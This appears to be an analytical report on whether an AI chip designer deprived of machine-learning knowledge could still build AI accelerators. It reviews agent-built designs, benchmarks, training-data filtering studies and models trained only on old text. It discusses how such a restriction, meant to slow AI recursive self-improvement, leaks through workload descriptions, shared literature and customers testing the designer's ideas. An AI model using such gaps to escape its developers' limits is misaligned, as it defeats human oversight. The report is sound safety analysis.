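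The gains also don't accumulate fully from one generation to the next. Trillium's wires were 6.2 percent shorter than in a human layout of the same chip, and the next chip will need a new layout. Still, a gain of a few percent is worth a lot to a company that buys many accelerators. OpenAI plans to deploy Jalapeño at gigawatt scale. Four percent of a gigawatt is 40 megawatts, enough to run about 57,000 more of the chips at their rated 700 watts, ignoring cooling and other equipment.

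### Whether this is a general-purpose improvement

Given the design of an existing AI chip, a restricted designer could make the chip smaller or faster without knowing what it computes. The same skills apply to many kinds of chip. AlphaChip has worked on both TPUs and ordinary processors, and many of the code changes that VPR-Evolve made for one design also helped with others.

A better TPU layout improves only TPUs, unlike a better manufacturing process, which can improve many kinds of chip. The people who supply the design direct the work towards AI, so withholding knowledge of machine learning from the system would do little to prevent such work. The system's makers would also have to control which designs it worked on. The system might be unable to help enforce this restriction, because it might not be possible to tell from a netlist with the labels removed that the chip was for AI.

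RTL shows the architects' design choices, including how many multipliers they used, how much memory they put beside the multipliers, and how many bits they used for each number. A restricted designer could copy the number formats from a TPU's RTL into its own chip.

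## AI agents that build accelerators from a specification or a paper

Writing the RTL for a whole accelerator is a much larger job than removing bits from a TPU circuit. In 2026, three projects gave AI agents that job, each for hardware that runs language models. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how agents turned a research paper on compressing the key-value cache into a design called VerTQ. Architect Labs, the company behind Frostbite, used its AI system to build an accelerator called Redwood. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably four coding agents could build circuits that match a reference program.

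People settled different parts of the design in advance.

| | AIChipBench | Redwood | VerTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2026 | August 2026 | May 2026 |
| People supplied | Exact arithmetic, module structure, tests | Architectural specification | One-page request, research papers, software version |
| Agents produced | RTL | RTL, tests, firmware, software for the chip | Architecture, RTL, tests, layout |
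| Time | Limit of 5 to 30 hours per attempt | Under two weeks | About 80 hours |

### Exactness and fidelity

Each AIChipBench task is to design a circuit that runs a small language model from the Qwen3.5, Gemma or Llama 3.2 family. Wang and colleagues first convert the model to integer arithmetic and write a reference program that specifies every detail, including the number of bits, the order of additions and the rounding of each result. An agent can send this program an input and receive the exact outputs, along with the values the circuit should store for later tokens. The agent can't read the program's code, though it could still learn a good deal about the network through repeated queries.

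A circuit can fail because it doesn't match the reference (a lack of exactness) or because the reference doesn't match the original model closely enough (a lack of fidelity). In the second case, even a perfect copy of the reference will be a poor language model.

For example, the reference rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. A circuit that rounds 2.5 up to 3 isn't exact, even if the language model would work just as well. To measure fidelity, Wang and colleagues give the reference and the original floating-point model the same text and count how often both rank the same next token first. They require 99 percent agreement on all but the two smallest tasks.

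A circuit can match its reference even when the reference doesn't agree closely enough with the original model, and the reverse can also happen. A circuit for Gemma 2 2B matched its reference on all 1,400 tests, but the reference agreed with the original model on only 98.4 percent of tokens. For Qwen3.6-27B, the reference agreed with the original model on 99 percent of tokens, but the circuit failed 18 of 1,400 tests.

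Wang and colleagues grade agents only on exactness, because they settle fidelity themselves when they write the reference. Settling fidelity requires either knowledge of neural networks or an accuracy test. For Gemma 2 2B, they tried eight other versions of the integer arithmetic, and seven reached 99 percent. More precise arithmetic took about 44 percent more logic and made the circuit 39 percent slower. An agent with only the reference would have had no reason to use more precise arithmetic.

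### Errors in stored values

A circuit that runs a language model has to store keys, values and other results for later tokens, and an error in these can stay hidden for a while. For example, a circuit might write each result to its cache without waiting for the next module to accept it. If that module is slow to respond, the circuit writes the result again, leaving an extra entry in the cache. Wang and colleagues built a small decoder with this fault. Its stored values were wrong from step 2, its scores for the next token were wrong from step 5, and it first chose a wrong token at step 6.

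They then varied the feedback agents received when a test failed. Four agents (Sol 5.6, Astra 6, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) made 384 attempts under each kind of feedback.

| Feedback after a failed test | Designs accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs only | 144 | 38% |
| Also whether any stored value is wrong | 208 | 54% |
| Also the location of the first wrong stored value | 295 | 77% |

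Feedback that located the first wrong value raised acceptance for every agent on every task in this comparison, by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points over feedback on outputs alone. Agent time per accepted design, counting failed attempts, fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5. For the small decoder, for example, this feedback showed that the cache held four valid entries at step 2 when it should have held two, which an engineer could act on without knowing what a key or a value is in attention.

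The benchmark covers 9,136 attempts. On the main set of tasks, the agents' acceptance rates ranged from 48 to 61 percent. For the four models that Wang and colleagues tested both ways, agents succeeded in 58 percent of attempts when they could adapt a working accelerator and 34 percent when they received only the interfaces between modules and some supporting parts. Time was also short. On one task, agents had 12 hours, and a full check of the reference design took 162 minutes.

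Acceptance required passing tests that the agents had never seen, but many accepted designs still had faults. Wang and colleagues retested 69 of them on new text and under new conditions, and 45 failed at least once within the 32 steps that the original tests had covered. But only 85 of 2,208 sequences went wrong. Of those, 29 failed when memory responded late, 28 after a reset, 19 when the cache was already partly full, and 9 on new text alone. In 17 of the 85, only stored values were wrong, so a test of outputs would have missed them.

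Agents also broke working designs when they tried to improve them. In a separate set of 1,536 attempts, each agent started with a correct circuit and had to make it at least 5 percent faster with at most 2 percent more logic. They succeeded 569 times, typically with gains of 12 to 17 percent, but ended 571 attempts without a correct design.

### Redwood's specification and its projected speed

Two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, which is meant for robots, drones and other devices that need fast answers on little power. An architectural specification normally sets out a chip's main units, how they connect and which number formats they support, so the architects probably made most of the decisions that required knowledge of AI.

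The AI system did the rest in under two weeks. *Redwood* (2026) reports that the system produced a performance model, the RTL, test environments, formal proofs, firmware and kernels (the routines that run on the chip) "with no human intervention below the specification". The chip is a mesh of matrix and vector units, and it can run attention and convert numbers to shorter formats without using a separate processor.

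The working hardware is an AMD FPGA, on which a version of the design called Redwood Nano runs at 250 MHz and generates text in real time with models such as Qwen. The headline performance figures are estimates for a chip that nobody has made. Architect Labs used measurements from the FPGA to estimate how the design would perform in Samsung's 8-nanometre process, the kind NVIDIA uses for its Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. It estimates that the chip would run at 1.75 times the Jetson's measured speed with 1.9 times lower power, or 3.4 times as much work per watt.

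Such a projection depends on assumptions about how a circuit will behave when engineers move it from an FPGA to a custom chip. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, notes that NVIDIA announced a successor to the Jetson Orin Nano in the same week. It is due in the first half of 2027, with twice the inference speed of the current Jetson Orin Nano Super.

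Redwood's turnaround time may matter more than its speed. When the architects change the specification, the system can regenerate and recheck the hardware in under 48 hours, apart from some tests of the whole chip. People who follow AI research could therefore revise the specification as models change and leave the engineering to a restricted designer. Architect Labs also reports that a Qwen model running on Redwood helped design the next version. The company calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement, which withholding machine learning from an AI is supposed to prevent.

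### From a compression paper to VerTQ

VerTQ implements TurboQuant, Google's method for storing keys and values in fewer bits. TurboQuant first applies a random rotation to each vector, which spreads large entries across the whole vector, much as a Hadamard transform does. The rotated entries follow a predictable distribution, so the method can round each one to the nearest of a few fixed levels. For keys, it stores one extra bit per entry to correct a bias that rounding introduces into attention scores.

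Krishna and colleagues gave their system, Design Conductor, a request of about a page. With it came the TurboQuant papers and an existing program that implements the method. The request fixed several things in advance:

- The hardware was a particular Xilinx FPGA, running at 125 MHz.
- Each entry of a key would take 3 bits plus the correction bit, and the uncompressed cache would use 16-bit floating-point numbers.
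- The demonstration would run the language model Qwen3-4B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.
- The circuit would probably sit between the processor and memory, where it would compress the cache and compute attention for one query at a time.

Over about 80 hours, the agents chose an architecture, wrote the RTL and tests, connected a simulation of the design to vLLM, and placed and routed the circuit for the FPGA. The FPGA has four dies with slow connections between them, so the agents fitted the circuit onto three and minimized crossings. The larger version has 5,129 arithmetic units and makes the cache 4.3 times smaller by storing each number in an average of about 3.7 bits instead of 16.

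The design also needs only a sixteenth as many multiplications in its innermost loop, and simple algebra can produce that saving. Each key in Qwen3-4B has 128 entries, but a 3-bit entry can take only eight values. The chip can add up the query entries paired with the same key value and then multiply each of the eight sums once. For example, if a query is (3, 4, 1) and a key is (0.5, 0.5, 2), then 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = (3 + 4) × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 5.5. This works for any list of numbers with few distinct values, so a restricted designer could find it in the TurboQuant program.

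The agents tested the design on data captured from Qwen3-4B. Because they had few simulation servers, the only test that covered all 36 of the model's layers used a 64-token text. They produced a complete FPGA design that works in simulation, but there is little evidence of how it performs on long texts, for which cache compression is most useful.

### Fitting an exponential unit to softmax

VerTQ computes attention with the FlashAttention method, which subtracts the largest score so far before taking an exponential, so the inputs to the exponential are never positive and the results always lie between 0 and 1. The agents built an exponential unit optimised for the values that occur in softmax rather than for all numbers.

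They got it wrong at first, because their polynomial for negative inputs had too large an error in some cases. They replaced it with a fifth-order Taylor polynomial,

eˣ ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + x⁵/120.

The circuit evaluates this polynomial by Horner's method, which avoids computing powers of x separately by nesting the terms. At x = −0.5, the first four terms give 0.6042 and all six give 0.60651; the true value is 0.60653. The approximation is accurate only near zero. At x = −3 it gives −0.65 instead of 0.05, so a circuit has to bring such inputs closer to zero first, for example by splitting off whole powers of two, as FlashAttention-4 does.

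A restricted designer could also build such a unit. They could see from the recorded data which inputs occur and how often, and could prove from the subtraction in the code that none is positive. But longer texts could produce values that are rare or absent in a recording of 64 tokens, and the unit might be less accurate for those values.

Deciding how much error to accept is harder. VerTQ uses 16-bit arithmetic where it can, so its results differ slightly from those of the Python reference program. The agents spent a lot of their time tracing each difference to its cause and judging whether it was a bug or an acceptable loss of precision. Agents in AIChipBench don't have to make this judgment, because any difference from the reference counts as an error. Knowing how neural networks respond to small errors was more likely to help with this judgment than with anything else the agents did for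 VerTQ.

### An encryption core and a network switch

The same system built a circuit for AES, the standard method of encrypting data. Krishna and colleagues asked for the highest possible throughput with a 128-bit key, named an established encryption library as the reference, and said delay, power and area didn't matter. The agents' circuit accepts one 128-bit block per clock cycle. On an FPGA at 1 GHz, it encrypts 128 gigabits per second. A version laid out for a 7-nanometre process reaches about 410 gigabits per second at 3.2 GHz. Krishna and colleagues say these speeds compare favourably with commercial AES cores.

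An encryption circuit has to be exact, or the receiver can't decrypt the message. The agents could therefore check the AES core against official test cases and about 100,000 random ones without judging whether an error was tolerable. The AES core took about 60 percent as long as VerTQ, and its tokens cost a third as much. AES is also a much simpler computation, so not having to make numerical judgements explains only part of the difference.

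People had more influence on the AES core than one might think from its short prompt. The agents used large lookup tables in the FPGA version and a chain of 60 short stages in the 7-nanometre version. Krishna and colleagues had told the agents in their second request that lookup tables would be too slow in the new process and that the circuit should be divided into many stages, but they present the change as the agents' choice.

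For another design, people specified nearly everything. The agents modified a network switch to add up numbers from four incoming packets and send out the totals, an operation that groups of chips need when they train a neural network together. The request set the packet format, the number of adders, the buffering and the order in which results leave the switch. AI came up in only one sentence of the request, which explained the feature's purpose, and the agents could have done the work without it. The work took less than four hours, by Krishna and colleagues' relative figures.

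### Extracting a workload from scientific code

In all of these projects, people chose the computation that the hardware would perform. Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *A3D*, automated much of that choice for scientific software. People supply a program, a typical job for it to run, and instructions for compiling it. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then carry out the following steps:

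1. Run the program and measure which functions take the most time.
2. Trace the data these functions depend on, and record their inputs and outputs during a real run.
3. Rewrite each function in a form that a standard tool can turn into RTL, and check it against the recording.
4. Shorten the numbers by trial and error, as long as the program still works correctly.
5. Generate many versions of the circuit and keep those with the best combinations of speed and area.

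The first two steps produce a workload description, and the recorded outputs serve as a limited reference. The agents applied the method to eight functions from LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, and QMCPACK, which simulates electrons in materials. They tried 3,216 versions, of which 1,036 produced working circuits and 92 were worth keeping.

One of these functions belongs to SNAP, a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms. The function describes the arrangement of each atom's neighbours, which the learned part of the model uses to predict forces. The agents found the function because it was slow, and converted its nested loops, sines and cosines as they would those of any other function. It contains no trained network, so this example gives little evidence of how the method would handle one.

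Nallathambi and colleagues' fastest design for one LAMMPS function was slower than NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and other devices. In simulation, the design took 7.85 milliseconds, compared with 2.1 for the Jetson. It drew less power but ran for longer, so it consumed slightly more energy, 8.2 millijoules compared with 7.6.

The agents also depended on a structure that people had built for them. A single agent prepared one function correctly in 24 of 75 trials. Success rose to 42 of 73 when specialist agents divided the job, to 45 of 60 with custom software tools, and to 29 of 30 when other agents checked the work.

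A restricted designer could apply the fourth step to a neural network if it had an accuracy test. However, one of A3D's agents begins by reading the source code to learn what the program is for, so the system was not designing without that knowledge.

### Which steps needed machine learning

All of these systems used models trained on material about machine learning, so none of the projects tests whether a designer without that knowledge could do the same work. An agent that builds a Llama decoder correctly, for example, may be relying on the many explanations of Llama in its training data.

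Microsoft researchers Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026) withheld a different kind of knowledge in *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 tune 15 features of a simulated GPU for a set of nine matrix products. In some runs the agent saw the features' names, such as cache size. In others it saw only variables called x₀ to x₁₄, each between 0 and 1, and unlabelled results from the same simulator. With the names, its best designs ran the products in an average of 719 microseconds, compared with 820 without them, and it needed 58 simulations per run instead of 194.

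This advantage shrank when a second agent criticised each proposal. The best design without names was then within 0.8 percent of the best design with them, although the averages still differed by about 5 percent. These figures are rough because there were only five or six runs of each kind.

Sharan and colleagues hid knowledge of hardware from the agent, but a restricted designer would have that knowledge. In the runs with names, the agent noticed that some matrix products were limited by memory bandwidth and others by arithmetic, and it divided the chip's area accordingly. It also cut the caches too far, saw one product slow down, and reversed the change. This is roofline reasoning, which requires only the sizes of the matrices. The experiment therefore suggests that a restricted designer would keep the knowledge that helps most with this kind of tuning.

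The same is probably true of writing and debugging RTL. Wang and colleagues classified the main faults in 36 AIChipBench designs that passed the public tests but failed the final ones. They attributed 13 to connecting modules, 13 to stored values or the rules for passing data between modules, and 10 to arithmetic. These are hardware errors, which knowledge of machine learning would do little to prevent. The evidence is weaker for designs that failed earlier, because some may have failed when the agent misunderstood the network.

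Knowledge of the network would have helped agents most when they had to build a decoder from interfaces alone. A model trained on text about Llama can use what it learned about how attention, normalisation and the cache fit together to fill in whatever the documents leave out. A restricted designer would need to be given the equations, which people could write down in a few pages. Knowledge of language models would also help with the software around the chip. VerTQ's agents had to connect their design to vLLM, and Redwood's system had to write kernels for modern AI models. A restricted designer would need documentation for both tasks, and would learn a good deal about language models by reading it.

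The designer could not learn from equations and manuals how much error a network can tolerate. People had already answered most of that question for AIChipBench, by setting the integer arithmetic, and for VerTQ, by choosing TurboQuant and its 3 bits. Without those choices, a restricted designer would have needed an accuracy test and a search like A3D's.

A designer without access to machine learning research would have found it much harder to propose VerTQ. The idea required knowing that the key-value cache was straining memory supplies and that Google had a way to shrink it. Google announced TurboQuant on 24 March 2026, and Krishna and colleagues published their hardware design on 7 May. Such a designer could have done much of the engineering in those six weeks, but someone would have had to give it the TurboQuant paper.

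## Removing one field from a model's training data

Every language model that has designed hardware so far learned about machine learning in training. To produce a designer without that knowledge, developers would have to leave the subject out of the model's training data and then give it work that didn't teach it the subject.

Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it knows isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), an overview of AI models limited to historical knowledge, reports that prompting a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended years earlier doesn't reliably work, especially when the later knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. Knowledge of machine learning would often bear on chip design in this indirect way. A model could choose 8-bit multipliers because it had learned that neural networks tolerate them, and then justify the choice by the chip area saved.

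### Filtering documents

The alternative is to remove the material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological hazards. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models on 550 billion tokens each, some with the hazardous material and some without.

Software first searched each document for terms on a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. More than 90 percent of the documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged and stayed in the training data. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder filter, used in the last stage of training, passed them to a small language model that had learned from labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and nearly half of them were kept. The small model used less than 1 percent as much computing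 as the training did.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they rated each possible answer separately. Their scores also fell when such questions were in the ordinary multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The unfiltered model had little knowledge to remove. It was trained only until it could answer half the questions on a standard test, on which guessing scores 25 percent and always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. The researchers used harder versions of the test to reduce this problem. A frontier model learns far more than these models did, and it might piece together more from whatever the filter missed.

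### Filtering tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole paper, even if only one paragraph is about the forbidden subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the relevant words, with the aim of removing medicine and keeping biology. A classifier estimated how likely each token was to be medical, using the text on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can belong to virology or to computer security. They then either let the model read the medical tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

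Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. They increased the training text in proportion to the number of weights, so computing grew with the square of the number of weights. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing would therefore be about 84 times smaller, with about 21 million weights. That is smaller than any model in the comparison, so the exact factor is uncertain.

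The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and their answers to common health questions were about ten times less likely to be correct. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects barely changed.

Filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a restricted designer, but a very large model could still learn a good deal about the removed subject. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁷ operations and the factor stayed at 7,000, the model would know about as much about that subject as one trained with 1.4 × 10²³ operations, nearly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

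In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of all tokens. They went further than filtering by taking a step, once every 50 training steps, that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The table gives results for their largest model, which has about a billion weights. Each figure is the rise in loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with no filtering, so a larger number means the model gave the correct answers a lower probability.

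| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering plus training against medicine | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

With either kind of filtering alone, the damage to biology was about a third of the damage to medicine. When Glarou and Jaggi added training against medicine, the ratio fell to about a seventh, although it was a quarter in their smallest model. These results show more damage to biology than Rathi and Radford's exam scores suggest, partly because loss can rise before a model starts choosing wrong answers. For a restricted designer, the neighbouring field would be hardware engineering, the one subject it has to excel in.

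### Why machine learning would be harder to remove

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removed machine learning from a model's training data but kept hardware engineering. The closest is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used a keyword filter to remove text about AI systems to study whether such text affects how models behave. The filter flagged 9.30 percent of the main training data, and the resulting models did about as well as others on tests of ability. But the filter targeted discussion and portrayals of AI, not explanations of how to train a network, and the result provides no specific evidence about chip design.

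Hardware engineering and machine learning now share much of their literature. A model trained to design chips without learning about machine learning would still need recent chip papers, manuals and benchmarks, and these are full of AI workloads. Many of Dally's figures for the energy used by arithmetic, for example, come from talks about deep learning. A document filter strict enough to remove machine learning would probably also remove most of what engineers have published about accelerators in the past decade. STEM AI, Hubinger's proposal to train a model only on science and engineering, would avoid this problem by keeping both fields in the training data.

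A token filter could remove the explanations and keep the circuit descriptions, but those descriptions would still contain a lot of information about what works. Suppose a paper states that a chip has 65,536 8-bit multipliers because neural networks tolerate rounding. Without the last five words, the sentence still shows that the chip's designers considered that number and type of multiplier worth building. A model trained on such text would learn enough about the proportions and number formats of successful AI chips to imitate a recent accelerator, without learning the reasons for its design.

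The filter would also have trouble with words that mean different things in machine learning and electrical engineering. To an electrical engineer, a transformer changes voltages, and "training" can mean calibrating a fast connection when a computer starts up. Rathi and Radford's classifier, which used context to resolve such cases, still disagreed with their labels on about 11 percent of tokens.

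The mathematics is even harder to separate. Training a network takes linear algebra, statistics and numerical optimisation, and engineers use all three to fit transistor models to measurements and to place components on a chip. Aircraft designers work backwards through a simulation of airflow to find how drag depends on thousands of details of a wing's shape, which is the same calculation as backpropagation under another name. Removing that calculation from the training data would make the model worse at engineering, but leaving it in would teach the model the central method of deep learning. The model might still not know that anyone uses the method to fit language models.

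Developers could filter the training data by date instead of by subject. Using only text from before 2012 would exclude most of deep learning, but it would also exclude high-bandwidth memory and every manufacturing process introduced since. The data could still include papers from the 1980s that explain backpropagation.

### What one layer of a transformer reveals

Even after perfect filtering, somebody has to tell the designer what to build. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions, each meant to be easy to answer from the abstract of a biology paper. Their filtered models lacked the knowledge but did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Describing the workload to a restricted designer would give it knowledge in the same way.

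Suppose the designer receives a recording of Llama 3.1 8B processing a 1,000-token text, with all the names removed. Each of the model's 32 layers starts with a table of 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns.

| Step in the recording | What an engineer could infer |
|---|---|
| Rescale every row to a standard size | Rows are separate items, and their overall size carries little information |
| Multiply the table by three stored matrices, giving results with 4,096, 1,024 and 1,024 columns | The layer extracts three kinds of information from each item |
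| Rotate pairs of numbers in the first two results by angles proportional to the row number | The rows are in order, and the distance between them matters |
| Multiply each row of the first result by the rows of the second, up to its own position | The layer compares each item with itself and earlier ones, and never looks ahead |
| Take exponentials of these scores and divide by their sum | The scores become weights that add up to 1 |
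| Use the weights to average the rows of the third result, multiply by a fourth matrix, and add the answer to the original table | Each item collects information from the items it matches, as a correction to what was there before |
| Rescale again, expand each row to 14,336 numbers, apply a curve, shrink it back to 4,096, and add | The layer makes a second correction to each item separately |

The third row needs some knowledge of signal processing. If the program rotates one pair of numbers by 5 units and another by 3, their product depends only on the difference of 2, so the comparison depends on how far apart the rows are in the text, not where they are.

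The stored matrices in one layer contain about 218 million numbers, which never change. After the last layer, the program scores the final row against each of 128,256 stored vectors and turns the scores into probabilities. It picks one option, looks up a vector for it, and adds that vector to the table as the next row. A statistician would recognise a model that predicts the next symbol in a sequence from all the earlier ones, with about 8 billion constants that somebody had probably fitted to data. If the recording also showed which options the program picked, their frequencies might suggest human language, in which a few words make up much of any text.

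The designer would then know what the network computes, but could not tell from the recording what data the constants came from, why the model has 32 layers rather than 20, or how much its numbers could be rounded before it stopped working well.

The people ordering the chip could give the designer only a list of matrix sizes. That would be enough to size the chip, but a designer who never saw the exponentials and their sums could not find a method like FlashAttention, and one who didn't know that each row ignores later rows would not think to skip comparing them.

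### What a recording of training adds

A recording of a training run shows where the constants come from. If a layer multiplies its inputs X by weights W, the chip computes three products:

Y = XW, dW = XᵀG, dX = GWᵀ.

Here G contains the rates at which the final error changes with each entry of Y. The chip uses G to compute the same rates for each weight (dW) and each input (dX), then passes dX back to the previous layer.

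An engineer who knew calculus would recognise the chain rule. With a single weight of 0.5 and an input of 3, the output is 1.5. If the right answer is 2 and the error is half the squared difference, G is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and dW is 3 × −0.5 = −1.5. Subtracting a tenth of dW from the weight gives 0.65, and the output becomes 1.95.

Developers of language models commonly use a more elaborate update called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of its gradient g and one of g². Leaving out some small corrections, typical settings are

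m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, v ← 0.95v + 0.05g², w ← w − ηm/√v,

where η, the learning rate, controls the size of each step. A full recording would contain these settings, the rise and fall of η during the run, the number of examples in each step, and the random values from which the weights started. It would also contain the measure of error. For a language model this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the training text included, a capable engineer could repeat the run.

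The designer of a training chip needs some of this information. At four bytes each, the weights and the two running averages for Llama 3.1 8B take up 96 gigabytes. Inference needs only the weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The description therefore has to mention the averages, or the chip will have too little memory. But the numbers 0.9 and 0.95 and the value of η don't affect the chip's speed, so the people who write the description could replace them with placeholders. A description of an inference chip's workload can leave all of this out, so a developer worried about leakage might give a restricted designer only inference chips to work on.

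### Knowing a network and knowing how to improve its training

A designer who has seen one successful training run doesn't yet know how to improve on it. The recording contains no failures, so the designer can't tell from it which settings mattered and which were chosen out of habit. To find out whether a different update rule or number of layers would help, someone has to train networks and compare them. Small trials can mislead, as Agrusa and colleagues found with 4-bit training. Even if a restricted designer's makers can't withhold calculus, they can withhold the data and computing needed for these experiments.

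This protection has a gap, because some improvements to training come from general mathematics. Glarou and Jaggi trained most of their models' weights with Muon, a recent update rule that adapts a standard iteration from numerical linear algebra to even out each update's effect across directions. A numerical analyst who had studied a recording of ordinary training might well have proposed something similar. The designer couldn't test such an idea, but if it included the idea in a report, the AI company that ordered the chip could test it within days. Keeping the designer from running experiments therefore limits what the designer can learn much more than what its customers can learn.

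### Models trained only on old text

Models trained only on text from before a certain date provide some evidence about whether a model could rediscover a withheld subject. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They showed it a few short Python programs and asked it to write others. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, it changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the function that reverses the shift. A model with the same structure but trained on web text did far better. The pre-1931 model's results improved slowly but steadily with scale.

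*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla described to it experiments that led to quantum mechanics and relativity. On the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. But it mostly failed, and often only imitated the style of old physics. In another experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model the orbits in several simulated solar systems, and it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each one.

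Later knowledge is difficult to keep out of models trained on text from before a cutoff date, so an apparent discovery may be a leak. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to catch out-of-period text, but their model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Old books can have modern introductions, and archives sometimes record the wrong date. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of its base model includes some data from after 1900. Even stray mentions may matter, because *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that changing how many facts appear only once in training changes how many discoveries a model makes.

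Other AI systems used to build a model can also leak excluded knowledge into it. Levine and colleagues avoided modern AI software for reading scanned pages because it inserted modern facts. They did use Anthropic's Claude models to help teach theirs to hold a conversation, and after this training, an earlier version wrote in modern-style lists. A developer who used ordinary language models to teach or grade a restricted designer would similarly risk passing on knowledge of machine learning.

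Developers can at least test for leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 to check whether historical models contained information from after their cut-off dates. The researchers asked questions about the events and measured how well each model predicted descriptions of them. The predictions began to get worse around the cut-off and stayed worse afterwards. A developer could likewise measure how well a restricted designer predicts papers on machine learning. The results would be harder to interpret than those of a test about dates, since a model trained on enough statistics would predict many of those papers fairly well without having been trained on any of them.

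Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that the failures in physics have a deeper cause. Zahavy divides discovery into induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (working out what follows from premises) and abduction (proposing a new explanation), and argues that a language model could have derived the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's premises but could not have come up with the premises. This claim now looks too strong, because 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Mullainathan considers the result a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

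Even if Zahavy is right about physics, a restricted designer would have an easier task than Einstein did. Einstein had to find a theory that nobody had written down, whereas the designer would receive a finished network and only have to work out why somebody had built it that way. The designer would also be far more capable than the historical models, which are small and learned from badly scanned text. Those models' failures are therefore weak evidence that the designer would stay ignorant of how neural networks work. They may be better evidence about whether it would invent the next kind of network by itself, since it would then have no finished example to study.
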